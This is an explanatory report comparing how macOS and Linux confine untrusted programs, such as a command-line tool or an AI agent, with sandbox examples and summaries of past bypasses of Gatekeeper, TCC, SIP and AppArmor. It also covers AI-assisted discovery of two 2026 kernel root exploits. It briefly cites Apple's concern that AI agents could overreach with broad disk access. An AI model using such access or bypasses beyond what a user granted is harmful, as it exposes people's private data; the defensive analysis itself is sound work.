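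TCC also has to work differently for a command-line tool, because the tool has no window of its own. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) describes the attribution chain, which macOS uses to trace a command back to the application that started it. If Alice runs the photo tool in Terminal, macOS attributes the tool's requests to Terminal. If she allowed Terminal to read Documents last year so that she could list her files, the photo tool can now read Documents without a prompt, because it runs with ambient authority attached to an application instead of an account.

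The effect is larger if Terminal has Full Disk Access, a setting that exempts an application from most of TCC's restrictions on files. Many people grant it to Terminal to avoid interruptions. Every tool they run there, including an AI agent, can then read their email, messages and browsing history. Full Disk Access doesn't override file permissions, as The Eclectic Light Company points out, but those rarely stop a program that Alice runs herself.

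### Writing a sandbox for someone else's program

Alice can limit the tool herself with Seatbelt, the kernel sandbox on which the App Sandbox is built. A Seatbelt policy is called a profile. This one is for a photo tool installed outside her home directory:

```
(version 1)
(allow default)
(deny network*)
(deny file-read-data (subpath "/Users/alice"))
(deny file-write*)
(allow file-read-data file-write*
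    (subpath "/Users/alice/Pictures"))
```

The second line allows everything that no later line forbids. The next three stop the program from using the network, reading files in Alice's home directory or changing any files. The last rule makes an exception for the Pictures folder, which works because later rules take precedence over earlier ones.

If Alice saves the profile as photos.sb, she can start the tool with this command:

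```
sandbox-exec -f photos.sb phototool
```

sandbox-exec translates the profile into a compact form, passes it to the kernel and then turns into the photo tool. The limits also apply to any program the tool starts directly, and none of them can remove the limits. If the tool tries to read Alice's SSH key, the kernel returns an error. The tool can't borrow the key from her SSH agent either, because the rule against network connections also covers the local connections that the agent uses.

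The profile's second line allows everything else by default, so the tool can still have macOS open another application outside the sandbox. For example, it could save a script in Pictures and open it in Terminal. A profile that starts with "deny default" would be safer and would follow Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to list what a program may do. But Alice would have to find out which system files and services the tool needs, often by running it repeatedly and reading the errors. Even her short profile may break the tool if it writes temporary files elsewhere.

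Apple deprecated sandbox-exec years ago and recommends the App Sandbox instead in the command's manual. But the App Sandbox is for developers who build and sign their own applications. It gives Alice no convenient way to restrict a tool that somebody else wrote, or to choose new limits each time she runs it. The Homebrew package manager, the build tool Bazel and several AI agents use sandbox-exec for this reason. Apple is unlikely to remove the underlying mechanism suddenly, because many of its own services use Seatbelt profiles. Other developers still face a risk, because Apple doesn't document the full profile language and could change it in any update.

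### Where the checks have failed

Researchers and criminals have repeatedly found ways around Gatekeeper. In early 2021, the Shlayer malware spread in applications that consisted of a script and lacked a standard information file. Because syspolicyd misclassified these applications, they opened without a warning even though they weren't notarized. The researcher Cedric Owens reported the flaw, and Apple fixed it that April. In 2022, Microsoft found that an archive could include an access rule that prevented macOS from adding the quarantine mark to the files inside. Apple fixed this too, but Gatekeeper depends heavily on that mark, which can be removed.

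TCC has had more such flaws. In 2020 a researcher gave tccd a false location for the user's home directory, so that it read a consent database the researcher had written. Apple fixed this, but in 2021 Microsoft got the same result by changing the home directory registered for the account, and Apple released another fix. The same year, malware called XCSSET placed its own program inside an application that already had permission to record the screen, which let it take screenshots without triggering a permission prompt.

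Other attacks bypassed the protected path. *Posts Tagged “Transparency Consent and Control (TCC)”*, an index to the blog of Mac developer Michael Tsai, lists one from July 2020 that used mount_apfs, a command for attaching disks. An attacker could attach a stored snapshot of the disk with file ownership ignored and read other people's files there. Apple responded by requiring a new entitlement.

SIP has failed in a similar way. Apple's installation software needs an exemption from SIP to update the system. In 2021 Microsoft showed that one exempt installer process started a shell, which read a settings file that root could edit, so root could write commands into that file and have them run with the exemption. The installer was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Tsai's *Posts Tagged “System Integrity Protection”* lists another bypass in July 2022 through PackageKit, which is part of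 the same installation software.

Apple has fixed flaws in macOS's app restrictions in different ways. Exploit Intel's *CVE 2025 43260* describes a flaw that let an app hijack entitlements granted to other apps. Apple fixed it in macOS 15.6 with better data protection. In the same release, Apple closed another route to protected data by removing the vulnerable code, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE 2025 43198*. Two months later, it blocked unsigned services from launching on Intel Macs, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE 2025 43321*. Removing code or banning a category of programs is more reassuring than adding another special case, because it leaves attackers less to exploit.

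In most of these attacks, the kernel's check worked as written. The attackers either made a process that the kernel relies on return a wrong result, or used a program exempt from the check. Each new exemption adds to the code that has to be correct, so Apple's own services are a large part of the trusted computing base for TCC and SIP.

### What macOS 27 changed

Apple released macOS 27 (Golden Gate) on 14 September 2026, according to iClarified's *macOS 27 Golden Gate Release Notes* (2026). This version moved the user's consent database from the Library folder of her home directory to a protected system container. In the old location, a program with Full Disk Access could edit the database and grant itself further permissions, such as access to the camera. According to Apple's beta notes, which Tsai reproduces, apps can no longer access the database directly.

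The move broke some legitimate software. In *User TCC DB inaccessible for CI setups*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer said that a company's automated tests relied on virtual machines with consent databases filled in beforehand. An Apple engineer replied that Apple had never documented the database's location for outside use, and suggested approving the permissions once by hand and then copying the virtual machine. In another thread, *Detecting Full Disk Access on macOS 27*, the maker of a backup program had been checking for Full Disk Access by trying to read the database, which now failed even when the user had granted access. Kevin Elliott, another Apple engineer, confirmed that there is no official way to detect the permission and advised checking a few of the files that the backup needs.

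The new location's protection depends on SIP. A commenter on Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* found that the user's database was still writable with SIP off. The separate system-wide database had not moved and was also writable with SIP off.

A second change affects the containers of sandboxed applications. Previously, macOS asked the owner when a program tried to open a container belonging to another developer's application. macOS 27 refuses by default, and the owner has to allow access in the settings. According to Crosley's *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, Apple lists this change under SIP, and applications from the same developer can still share data. The refusal appears only when a program tries to read a file, and it can look as though the file is missing. The forum thread *Accessing preferences in another app's sandbox* describes a case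 on the fourth beta in which an installer could no longer change a screensaver's settings, and the same change failed in Terminal even with sudo.

Unsandboxed applications have no containers, and many keep their data in a folder called Application Support. The post that Tsai reproduces reports that macOS 27 protects some of these folders too. Terminal could no longer open Firefox's profile folder, but it could still open the data of MacPass, a password manager. The post's author traced the difference to a list of selected applications inside a system process. Apple apparently intends to update the list through XProtect.

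For Alice this may be the most valuable change, because a browser profile contains her login cookies. The old design protected such data only if the application's developer had adopted the App Sandbox. But Apple chooses which applications to include, and leaving out a password manager is hard to defend. Commenters on Tsai's post also complained that Firefox users sometimes need to edit or restore files in that folder by hand, and wanted a way to opt out.

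Similar complaints predate macOS 27. In *macOS Tahoe 26.4*, a post on Apple's support forum, a user reports that a third-party application had marked files in a project folder with the hidden label that ties documents to particular apps. Terminal could then no longer read them, even with Full Disk Access. The user asked how to override the label without turning off SIP.

Companies that manage their employees' Macs get stricter controls. Apple's app management notes, published before the release, describe a list of programs allowed to run on a supervised Mac, which blocks most others. This would stop an unknown photo tool more reliably than Gatekeeper, which depends on a quarantine mark. The list suits an office with a fixed set of programs better than it suits Alice, who would have to maintain it herself.

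### Full Disk Access and AI agents

In early October 2026, Apple announced that it would tighten Full Disk Access. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* that Apple believed some developers' use of the permission could put private data at risk, from documents to web history, and that the people affected might not realise how much they had exposed. Apple expected the danger to grow as AI agents became more capable and autonomous. It promised to require explicit action from the user but gave no date.

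Apple described Full Disk Access as a way to let backup programs work. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, called this "nonsense". The applications with the permission on his MacBook included launchers, a news reader, Apple's own Pixelmator Pro and a football game. He still thought Apple was right to worry about agents. His list also supports Apple's case, because a football game is unlikely to need access to his email.

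In macOS 27.2, a single permission called Device Control and Data Access covers many powers. Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, quotes Apple's description, which includes sending email, recording the screen, monitoring the keyboard and controlling any application. Apple published details of a change on 16 November, with the second beta of macOS 27.3, and Pogorelec (2026) reported them the next day in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*. The beta splits the permission into Accessibility and System & App Protection Override. Accessibility is for assistive technologies, such as software that helps disabled people use a Mac. System & App Protection Override is for other programs that control applications, and Alice can restrict it to particular applications, for instance by letting an agent operate Mail but not Messages.

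The beta also lets her choose individual protected folders instead of granting Full Disk Access. According to *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026), she can still grant Full Disk Access by adding the application by hand and clicking "Bypass System Protections" instead of the default, "Choose Folders". She then has to click a red button for each type of data the application could reach, turn the permission on and enter her password. A warning symbol stays next to the application in the settings.

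The third beta added what Apple calls Private Folders. *Sabe quantos emails e mensagens expõe ao dar acesso a uma app* (Neto, 2026) explains that when an application wants the Mail or Messages folder, the prompt shows how many emails or messages it contains and how old the oldest are, and warns that the application will be able to read future messages. These figures are a better basis for a decision than the developer's explanation, because macOS counts the messages itself.

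The table shows how far each change had got by 6 December 2026.

| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| User's consent database closed to applications | Part of macOS 27; in Apple's beta notes, with developers reporting the effects |
| Other developers' containers closed by default | Part of macOS 27; in Apple's beta notes, with developers reporting the effects |
| Data folders of some unsandboxed applications protected | Found by a user of macOS 27, who knew of no documentation |
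| Folder-by-folder choice and System & App Protection Override | Announced by Apple; available only in the macOS 27.3 beta |
| Private Folders with message counts | Available only in the third beta of macOS 27.3; may still change |
| Entitlements that keep the old behaviour for backup and assistive software | Developers can request them; Apple has promised more details |

Granting access to chosen folders is better than granting access to everything, but macOS makes it hard to do well. Tsai points out that an application can't request specific folders or check which ones it has been granted, so its developer has to write instructions for Alice to follow in the settings. There is also no read-only option, so an agent that only needs to search her email could also delete it.

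Tsai also reports that TCC is unreliable. When some of his customers add an application to the Full Disk Access list, it doesn't appear. If resetting the permissions fails, they may have to turn off SIP to repair the database, or even reinstall macOS. Their Macs are less protected while SIP is off, and they may not turn it back on.

Gruber, who had complained in 2024 about repeated prompts, welcomed the new design and thought it gave users more control. People who run agents were less pleased. In Tsai's *System & App Protection Override* (2026), the developer Peter Steinberger complains of new warnings when he wanted agents to work without "constant babysitting". His Mac had no private data on it, so the prompts interrupted the work and protected almost nothing. They would be more useful to someone whose agent runs on a Mac that also holds years of email.

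The new rules apply only to new requests, so existing permissions remain in force. If Alice gave Terminal Full Disk Access years ago, upgrading to macOS 27.3 won't prompt her to review it, and an agent she starts there can still read her email. To prevent this, she would have to remove the permission herself in the settings.

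## How does Linux confine a program?

On most Linux desktops, a program that Alice installs runs without a sandbox and never has to ask her for access. If she gets the photo tool through npm or the usual package manager of Debian, Fedora or Ubuntu, it can read her whole home folder, including her SSH key and her browser's cookies. *A Study of Application Sandbox Policies in Linux* (Dunlap, Enck and Reaves, 2022) notes that such programs can also use attached devices such as a webcam. Running without a sandbox was still the default in 2026. A Mac, by contrast, asks Alice before an unsandboxed program opens her Documents folder.

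The Linux kernel has tools that can confine a program much more tightly than this, but a distribution, a developer or Alice must first apply them to that program.

### The kernel's tools

Namespaces limit what a process can see. A process in its own mount namespace has its own folder tree, and if that tree doesn't include Alice's .ssh folder, the process can't find it. Other namespaces can hide other running programs or leave the process with no network except a connection to itself. Creating most namespaces requires root's powers. If the distribution allows it, an ordinary program can get these powers by first creating a user namespace, where it counts as root.

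Seccomp filters limit which system calls a process can make. Any program can apply a filter to itself and its children without root, for example to block ptrace, the call that debuggers use to control other programs. But a filter can check only the numbers in a call. When the photo tool opens a file, it passes the memory address of the file's name, and the filter can't read the name at that address. Seccomp can stop the tool from opening files altogether, but it can't allow Pictures and refuse .ssh. Filters are also hard to write. *Threadbox* (2025) describes a study in which some experienced developers wrote filters that allowed more calls than their programs needed.

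SELinux and AppArmor are security modules that enforce mandatory rules, which only root can load or change. SELinux, which Fedora uses, gives every process and file a label and allows or denies access based on those labels. AppArmor, which Ubuntu and Debian use, gives each confined program a profile listing the file paths it may use. On desktops, both mainly confine system services. By default, Fedora runs the programs Alice starts under a label that barely restricts them, and AppArmor doesn't restrict programs without a profile. Ubuntu has added many profiles since 2025, though it warns in its release notes that they may break unexpected uses of the programs.

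Landlock, which became part of Linux in 2021, lets any program limit its own access to files and the network. The program doesn't need root privileges or a namespace to do this.

### Landlock in three steps

If the maker of the photo tool wanted to confine it to the Pictures folder, the code would look roughly like this:

```
# 1. List the actions to forbid by default
rules = create_ruleset(read, write, execute, connect)

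# 2. Add exceptions
add_rule(rules, "/usr", read, execute)
add_rule(rules, "/home/alice/Pictures", read, write)

# 3. Apply the rules, permanently
set_no_new_privs()
restrict_self(rules)
```

The real functions take more arguments. The second-to-last line prevents the tool from gaining privileges by starting a program that runs as root, such as sudo. Landlock requires ordinary programs to take this step. Once the last line runs, the kernel refuses every listed action that isn't covered by an exception. The tool and any program it starts can add restrictions but never remove them.

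A malicious maker would leave this code out. Alice can still use Landlock through a launcher that restricts its own process and then runs the photo tool in it, much as sandbox-exec does on a Mac. The kernel's source code includes a sample launcher.

The Linux kernel documentation of October 2026 lists several limits of Landlock. Landlock can't yet stop a program from checking a file's size and date or changing its permissions. Files that the program opened before Landlock restricted it stay open. Network rules restrict connections only by port, so if the tool may use port 443 to fetch updates, it can also send Alice's photos to any server that listens on that port.

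Other limits depend on the kernel version. Ubuntu 26.04 came with Linux 7.0, which has version 8 of Landlock (Noack, 2026, *samples/landlock*). Version 8 can't block connections to sockets that have a file name. SSH agents use such sockets, so the photo tool could still use Alice's key. Version 9 can block these connections.

Version 8 also controls only TCP, the protocol behind most connections, so a program could still send data over UDP, the other common protocol. *Merge tag 'landlock-7.2-rc1'* (Torvalds, 2026) added controls for UDP to Linux 7.2 in June.

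The documentation advises developers to check the version at startup and drop any restriction that the kernel doesn't support. This keeps programs working on older systems, but Alice may get weaker protection than the developer intended without knowing it. The agent sandbox in *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) instead won't run below a minimum version.

### From bubblewrap to Flatpak

bubblewrap is a small program that builds a sandbox from namespaces. Alice could use it to run the photo tool like this:

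```
bwrap --unshare-all \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr \
  --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --proc /proc --dev /dev \
  --bind /home/alice/Pictures /home/alice/Pictures \
  phototool
```

The first option puts the tool in new namespaces, including one without a network. The sandbox starts empty, and the other options add the installed programs and libraries as read-only files, a minimal set of devices, and the Pictures folder. If the tool looks for the SSH key, the kernel reports that no such file exists. The tool can't reach the SSH agent either, because the agent's socket is outside these folders. The tool still inherits Alice's environment variables, where developers often keep access tokens, unless she adds an option to clear them.

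The critic madaidan praises bubblewrap for having few features, since a small program has fewer flaws, but notes that using it well requires a decent knowledge of files and system calls.

Flatpak does that work for Alice. Each application comes with a manifest in which its packager lists the permissions it needs. Flatpak turns this list into instructions for bubblewrap, adds a seccomp filter that blocks some risky calls, and filters the application's messages on D-Bus, the service through which desktop programs communicate. If the manifest lists no permissions, the application can use a private folder but not the rest of Alice's home folder or the outside network. Alice can change the permissions later with a command or with Flatseal, a graphical tool.

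Snap, Ubuntu's own format, relies on AppArmor instead. Its "home" permission covers the ordinary files in Alice's home folder but not hidden ones such as .ssh and .bashrc. Snaps in "classic" mode have no sandbox, and the Snap Store must approve each one by hand. On distributions without AppArmor, such as Fedora, most of Snap's protections don't work.

Sandboxing doesn't suit every program. According to the Linux news site LWN, quoted in *Is a web browser _less_ secure when run within a Flatpak?* (swilmet, 2025), applications can't use bubblewrap inside Flatpak. Browsers rely heavily on their own sandboxes to isolate hostile pages from the rest of the browser. Packaging a browser as a Flatpak can protect Alice's files from the browser but make it harder for the browser to contain its pages.

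Users also face a trade-off between confinement and vetting. Schwartz defended the vetting done by distributions, but excluded snaps, Flatpaks and npm from that defense. If Alice replaces a distribution package with a Flatpak, she may get a program that is sandboxed but that fewer trusted people have looked at.

### Granting one file

The Flatpak file dialog that grants access to a single file is a portal, a service that runs outside the sandbox. In a sandboxed photo editor, it works like this:

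1. Alice clicks "Open", and the editor asks the file portal for a file over D-Bus.
2. The portal displays a file dialog. It runs with Alice's full access, but the editor can't see the list of files or make the choice for her.
3. She picks holiday.jpg.
4. The portal makes that file appear at a special path inside the sandbox and sends the path to the editor.

Other portals handle the camera, screen sharing and notifications. A portal works only if the program calls it. The common toolkits call portals automatically for standard dialogs, but a music player that scans a folder at startup never shows a dialog. A commenter on LWN explains that programs have always opened such files instantly, without waiting for anyone to decide. This is one reason Flatpak also lets a packager grant a fixed permission for the home folder in advance.

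Ubuntu is testing a method that doesn't need the developer's help, which Calder's *Permissions Prompting* describes for snaps. When a snap tries to open a file in Alice's home folder, AppArmor pauses the request in the kernel and passes it to snapd, the service that manages snaps. The service looks for an earlier decision and, if it finds none, has another program ask Alice. Her answer can apply once, for the session or permanently, and to one file or a whole folder. The kernel then allows or refuses the request.

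This is close to what TCC does on a Mac, and it also covers the camera and the microphone. But it applies only to snaps, so Alice won't see a prompt if she installs the photo tool through npm. Even for snaps, it covers only access that the snap's permissions would otherwise have allowed. According to Ubuntu's *What's new in security for Ubuntu 26.04 LTS?*, the feature is experimental and off by default.

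### The screen and the keyboard

A file sandbox is of little use if the program inside can type commands into Alice's terminal, as X11 allows. Wayland prevents this. Each application communicates only with the compositor, the program that draws the desktop, and the compositor sends key presses only to the window Alice is using. On GNOME, Ubuntu's standard desktop, a video-calling application can share the screen only through a portal, where Alice chooses a window.

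Ubuntu's main desktop has run only on Wayland since version 25.10. Kubuntu, its KDE variant, also uses Wayland by default in 26.04 and no longer installs the X11 session, OpenSourceFeed reports. Other desktops, including Xfce and MATE, can still run on X11. Older applications run on Wayland through a compatibility layer called XWayland. They can still spy on one another there, but not on applications that use Wayland directly.

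Wayland mostly helps against programs already in a sandbox. An unsandboxed photo tool can edit .bashrc, a file of commands that runs whenever Alice opens a terminal. One added line can load the attacker's code into every program she starts from that terminal, and that code can record what she types.

### How many Flatpaks ask for broad access?

Because .bashrc is in the home folder, a Flatpak with permission to write to the whole folder can escape its sandbox the same way. Dunlap and his colleagues examined 283 applications that were available both as Flatpaks and as snaps in 2020. Of the Flatpaks, 58.3% had permissions strict enough to prevent such escapes, compared with 90.1% of the snaps. About 118 of the Flatpaks could therefore escape without exploiting any flaw.

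Snap's "home" permission excludes hidden files, which helps explain the gap. The study measured whether an application could escape, so a snap that can read every document Alice has may still count as contained. The 90.1% figure is therefore more reassuring about her SSH key, which is normally kept in a hidden folder, than about her tax returns.

madaidan's undated count found that about 550 applications, or 30% of the repositories on Flathub, the main Flatpak store, had access to the home folder or to most of the disk. They included GIMP, LibreOffice, VLC, Audacity and Visual Studio Code, so Alice is likely to meet the problem more often than 30% suggests. Both counts are several years old.

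The permissions improved in the ten months to July 2021, when about 30% of the applications in the study changed their policies, mostly by adding narrow permissions or replacing broad ones. Flatpak's *Sandbox Permissions* advises packagers to use portals, to prefer read-only access, and to request the music or download folder instead of the whole home folder. According to Flatpak's documentation, even access to the whole home folder doesn't directly include the private folders of other Flatpaks, where a browser installed as a Flatpak keeps its cookies. An application that escapes the sandbox through .bashrc can read these folders too.

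### The price of user namespaces

bubblewrap and most browsers build their sandboxes with user namespaces. A program that counts as root in its own namespace has no extra power over Alice's files. But it can use parts of the kernel that previously served only the real root, such as the code that sets up disks and firewalls, and that code has many flaws.

Suppose the photo tool creates a user namespace and a network namespace. It can then set firewall rules for its private network, which is harmless in itself. But if the kernel's firewall code mishandles a malformed rule, the tool can exploit the bug to corrupt the kernel's memory and become root on the whole computer.

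Debian's *Bug#1012547* (2022), a request to disable unprivileged user namespaces by default, lists six kernel flaws since 2019 that this would have blocked. *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10* (Loutfi, 2023) cites a Google report in which 44% of exploits needed user namespaces. Researchers had submitted the exploits to a reward programme, so the figure doesn't show how often criminals use this route. Eric Biederman, who wrote much of the feature, agreed in 2024 that it "undoubtedly" enlarges the attack surface for ordinary users.

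Switching off unprivileged user namespaces creates a different risk. As McVittie explained in 2024, bubblewrap and Chromium's sandbox would then have to start as root, and a flaw in either could give an attacker root access. Firejail, another sandboxing program, already starts as root, and madaidan points to a series of flaws in it that allowed this. Demi Marie Obenour of Invisible Things Lab, the company behind Qubes OS, objected in *Linux: Disabling network namespaces* (2024) that creating a sandbox would become a privileged operation. She preferred combining Landlock with seccomp, but doubted that they could yet do everything browsers need.

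Debian and Fedora leave user namespaces on. Ubuntu has tried to separate the programs that need them from the rest. Since version 24.04, AppArmor has let browsers and other known programs use user namespaces fully and restricted them for programs without a suitable profile.

Qualys found three ways around this restriction. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* explains one of them. Ubuntu installs busybox, a small collection of commands that includes a shell, and gives it a profile that allows user namespaces. The photo tool can start that shell and create a namespace from it. Ubuntu classifies the bypasses as limits of a hardening measure, not vulnerabilities, because they let a program do no more than it could on most other distributions.

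A stricter setting blocks some of these routes, but a contributor to the forum thread *Issues in Ubuntu 26.04* says that it breaks nearly all container managers that combine user namespaces with AppArmor namespaces. AppArmor also adds code that attackers can probe for flaws. According to Ubuntu's *AppArmor vulnerability fixes available*, Qualys reported nine flaws in AppArmor in 2026, some of which let an ordinary user become root.

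Landlock may offer a better compromise. From Landlock version 12, a sandbox can stop the program inside it from creating namespaces or using the root powers that come with them. The launcher can then use namespaces to build its sandbox without exposing the same kernel code to the photo tool.

### The same kernel with other defaults

Android's makers apply the Linux kernel's tools to every application. Each app gets its own user number, and Android has also enforced SELinux rules throughout the system since 2014 and applied a seccomp filter to all apps since 2017. The photo tool's maker can't opt out of these protections, and Alice doesn't have to write a profile.

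ChromeOS runs its system services in sandboxes made from namespaces and seccomp filters. It lets Alice run downloaded programs only in the browser or in the environments for Android and Linux software.

Qubes OS runs ordinary Fedora and Debian systems in separate virtual machines on Xen, a hypervisor, because its designers don't trust the Linux kernel to keep programs apart. By default, a program can become root inside its virtual machine without a password, since Qubes protects the boundary between machines rather than the one around root. Running several systems at once takes a lot of memory.

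Android and ChromeOS are therefore the better evidence that desktop distributions could confine programs with the kernel they already have. But their makers had an easier task, because they weren't adding limits to existing desktop programs.

### How much of madaidan's critique still holds?

madaidan argues that Linux has fallen far behind other desktop systems. The article is several years old, and parts of it no longer apply.

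| Claim | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary programs can read all the user's files and each other's data | Still true by default |
| A security module helps little if most programs run unconfined | Still true, though Ubuntu has added profiles |
| Flatpak lets applications choose their own permissions | Largely true, but the packager is often not the developer, and the user can tighten them |
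| Flatpaks can escape through X11 | Outdated for applications that use only Wayland; still true on X11 desktops |
| User namespaces keep exposing kernel flaws | Still true; Ubuntu restricts them, Debian and Fedora don't |
| Ordinary users can load eBPF programs, small pieces of code that run inside the kernel | Mostly outdated; the major distributions now disable this by default |
| Linux makes little use of memory-safe languages | Partly outdated; Ubuntu 26.04 uses Rust versions of sudo and the basic commands, but most of the kernel is still in C |
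| Many kernel fixes never get a CVE number | Outdated; since 2024 the kernel project has assigned numbers itself, and does so liberally |

The claims that matter most for Alice's photo tool are the least outdated. For example, a Rust version of sudo prevents some memory errors but doesn't stop the tool from showing her a fake password prompt.

madaidan is less fair to Flatpak, whose permissions the article calls too broad to be meaningful. Dunlap and his colleagues concluded that Flatpak and Snap do improve security, and that their data contradicted the common belief that Flatpak offers little. The two sides hardly disagree about the numbers. A large minority of Flatpaks have access that defeats the sandbox, and most don't. Alice is better off with a well-confined Flatpak than with the same program unconfined, but the label "Flatpak" doesn't tell her which kind she has.

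Developers of these systems mostly accept the criticism and explain why progress is slow. Besides the difficulty of sandboxing older programs without breaking them, McVittie cited a shortage of people. In GNOME, the work fell mostly to "the same few overworked developers" who maintained the rest of the desktop's core. He said that calls from security experts for Linux desktops to change did not produce code, and he asked those experts to help.

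The shortage continued into early 2025. Wick, in *Flatpak and Portals*, recalls that Flatpak maintainers had left, proposed features waited for months or years, and newcomers couldn't learn the code because nobody reviewed their work. Security fixes still went out. In November 2025, Wick (2025) reported in *Flatpak Happenings* that things were "a bit better". He had taken over maintenance, two of the project's veterans had found time to help, and he had just published the first release in six months. Vovk and Wick, in *Flatpak Next*, have since proposed a complete redesign of the portals, with a new service to identify applications and manage their permissions, but they give no timeline.

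## Is macOS or Linux more secure on the evidence?

macOS is safer than a typical Linux desktop in one respect that matters a great deal to Alice: by default, a program she installs can reach less of her data. People also compare the two systems by their kernel flaws, speed of patching, vulnerability counts, exploit prices and malware. None of these shows a clear winner, and some mostly measure other things, such as how many people own Macs.

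### Exposure by default

Anyone can check this measure by installing both systems and running the same program on each. The photo tool needs Alice's consent to open her Documents folder if it is a downloaded Mac application, but it can read her whole home folder if it is an ordinary Linux package.

macOS's advantage has gaps. Neither system protects a user's .ssh folder by default, and on macOS a tool run in Terminal may inherit Terminal's Full Disk Access. A Linux user who uses only well-confined Flatpaks on Wayland may expose less than a Mac user whose applications all come from outside the App Store.

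The expected harm from a program also depends on how likely it is to be hostile. Linux distributions have a good record of keeping malware out of their official collections, which may offset some of the difference for people who install nothing else. Alice gets her photo tool from npm, so she doesn't benefit from that record.

### Two kernel attacks of 2026

A kernel flaw can undo these protections on either system. In the spring of 2026, researchers showed that an ordinary account could gain root access on both macOS and Linux, with the two findings coming within weeks of each other.

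*Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) traces the Linux flaw of the same name to three kernel changes, made in 2011, 2015 and 2017. Each was reasonable on its own, but together they let an ordinary account alter the kernel's in-memory copy of a file that the account could only read. The file on disk stayed the same, so tools that check disk files for tampering would miss the change. Im's team gained root access on all four distributions it tested. The attack also works across containers, because containers on one computer share a kernel.

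Calif, a small security company, gained root access on macOS by combining two flaws in how the kernel handles its own memory. *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) locates both in the code that connects a Mac to file servers. In one, the kernel treated data of one type as another, and in the other, it gave a program memory that it had not cleared.

| | Copy Fail | Calif's macOS exploit |
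|---|---|---|
| Kind of flaw | One logic flaw | Two memory errors |
| Age | Exploitable since 2017 | Not published |
| Effect | Ordinary account to root; also crosses containers | Ordinary account to root |
| Systems | Nearly every distribution since 2017 | Demonstrated on macOS 26.4.1 with an M5 chip |
| Discovery | Reported to the kernel's developers on 23 March | Flaws found on 25 April, working exploit by 1 May |
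| Fix | In the main Linux source on 1 April; distributions followed at different times | In macOS 26.6 on 27 July |
| Details made public | 29 April | Flaws described on 27 July |

The macOS exploit is notable because it worked with Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) turned on. This feature of Apple's M5 and A19 chips is meant to stop attackers from exploiting memory errors. Tom's Hardware's *First Apple M5 memory exploit discovered using Anthropic AI, gives root access* outlines the mechanism, which works roughly as follows:

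1. The system divides memory into pieces of 16 bytes and gives each piece a 4-bit tag, a number from 0 to 15.
2. Code that receives a piece of memory gets a reference carrying the same tag.
3. At each access, the processor compares the two tags and blocks the access if they differ.

Suppose the kernel reserves 32 bytes for a file name and tags both the memory and the reference to it 5, and the next piece of memory is tagged 9. If a flaw makes the kernel use that reference to write a 33rd byte, the processor blocks the write because the tags don't match. Tags use 4 bits per 128 bits of memory, or about 3%. An attacker who guessed a tag at random would be right about once in 16 attempts, and a wrong guess can crash the computer.

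Calif believes its exploit is the first public one to defeat the macOS kernel on a chip with MIE. The company still considers MIE the best protection of its kind, and says Apple never meant it to stop every attack. MIE would probably not have stopped a flaw like Copy Fail, in which the kernel wrote through valid references to memory it should not have changed. Older Macs and most PCs that run desktop Linux lack MIE.

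AI helped find the flaws in both cases. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, suspected from earlier work that part of the Linux kernel might mishandle certain files. Theori's AI tool, Xint Code, received this idea in a short prompt and scanned the kernel's cryptographic code. About an hour later, it reported Copy Fail as its most serious finding.

Calif used Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had held back from general release, to help identify the macOS flaws and develop the exploit. According to Calif, the model found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known types, but getting past MIE took human expertise.

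Two cases can't establish which kernel has more flaws, because what researchers find depends on where they look. Calif came upon its macOS attack by accident, and it reported 38 flaws to Apple between March and late July. Both systems have had more root flaws than the two cases show. Theori's scan of Linux found at least one more way to become root, and Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6* (2026) has seven entries, besides those for the flaws Calif used, for flaws that might let an app gain root privileges.

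Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026) rates the flaw as a lower risk on single-user computers because an attacker first needs access to the machine. That is sensible advice for a company deciding which servers to patch first, but any program Alice installs already has that access. The photo tool could use Copy Fail to become root without waiting to capture her sudo password, and then hide itself. If she had sandboxed the tool, the flaw might have let it escape, although Im notes that a seccomp filter can block access to the part of the kernel that the attack needs.

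### How quickly fixes arrive

Linux developers fixed Copy Fail nine days after they received the report. The fix was in public source code for four weeks before the researchers announced the flaw, but many distributions still hadn't delivered it at that point. On 30 April, Tenable listed Arch Linux as patched, Ubuntu, SUSE and Red Hat as working on a patch, and Debian and Amazon Linux as vulnerable. Help Net Security's *Nine-year-old Linux kernel flaw enables reliable local privilege escalation (CVE-2026-31431)* found that Debian, Ubuntu, SUSE and Fedora had patches by 4 May, but Red Hat Enterprise Linux did not.

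Attackers were using the Copy Fail flaw before some Linux distributions had patched it. UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) passed on a report of real attacks on 30 April. By 4 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had added Copy Fail to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use.

Part of the delay arises because Linux's kernel developers and its distributions are separate groups, so someone has to warn the distributions before a dangerous flaw becomes public. Openwall hosts a private mailing list for these warnings. It recorded 44 of them from January to July 2025, with a median of seven days between warning and publication.

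According to Help Net Security, the researchers said distributions knew of Copy Fail in advance, but the researchers' own timeline mentions only the kernel's security team. Solar Designer (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, wrote that the distributions had not received a proper warning, and asked the kernel team to give them about a week's notice of such flaws in future. He didn't blame the researchers, because the kernel team and the distributions' private mailing list have different rules that are hard to satisfy together. For the same reason, Qualys had announced in March that it would stop warning the list about kernel flaws.

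Apple makes and distributes macOS, so it can deliver a fix to every supported Mac on the same day. Calif kept the details of two macOS flaws secret until Apple had patched them, so owners who updated promptly never faced a published attack. But the patches came 93 days after the flaws were discovered, while most major Linux distributions patched Copy Fail about six weeks after it was reported. Secrecy also helps only if nobody else finds the flaw, and Apple credits four people or teams besides Calif with reporting one of the two.

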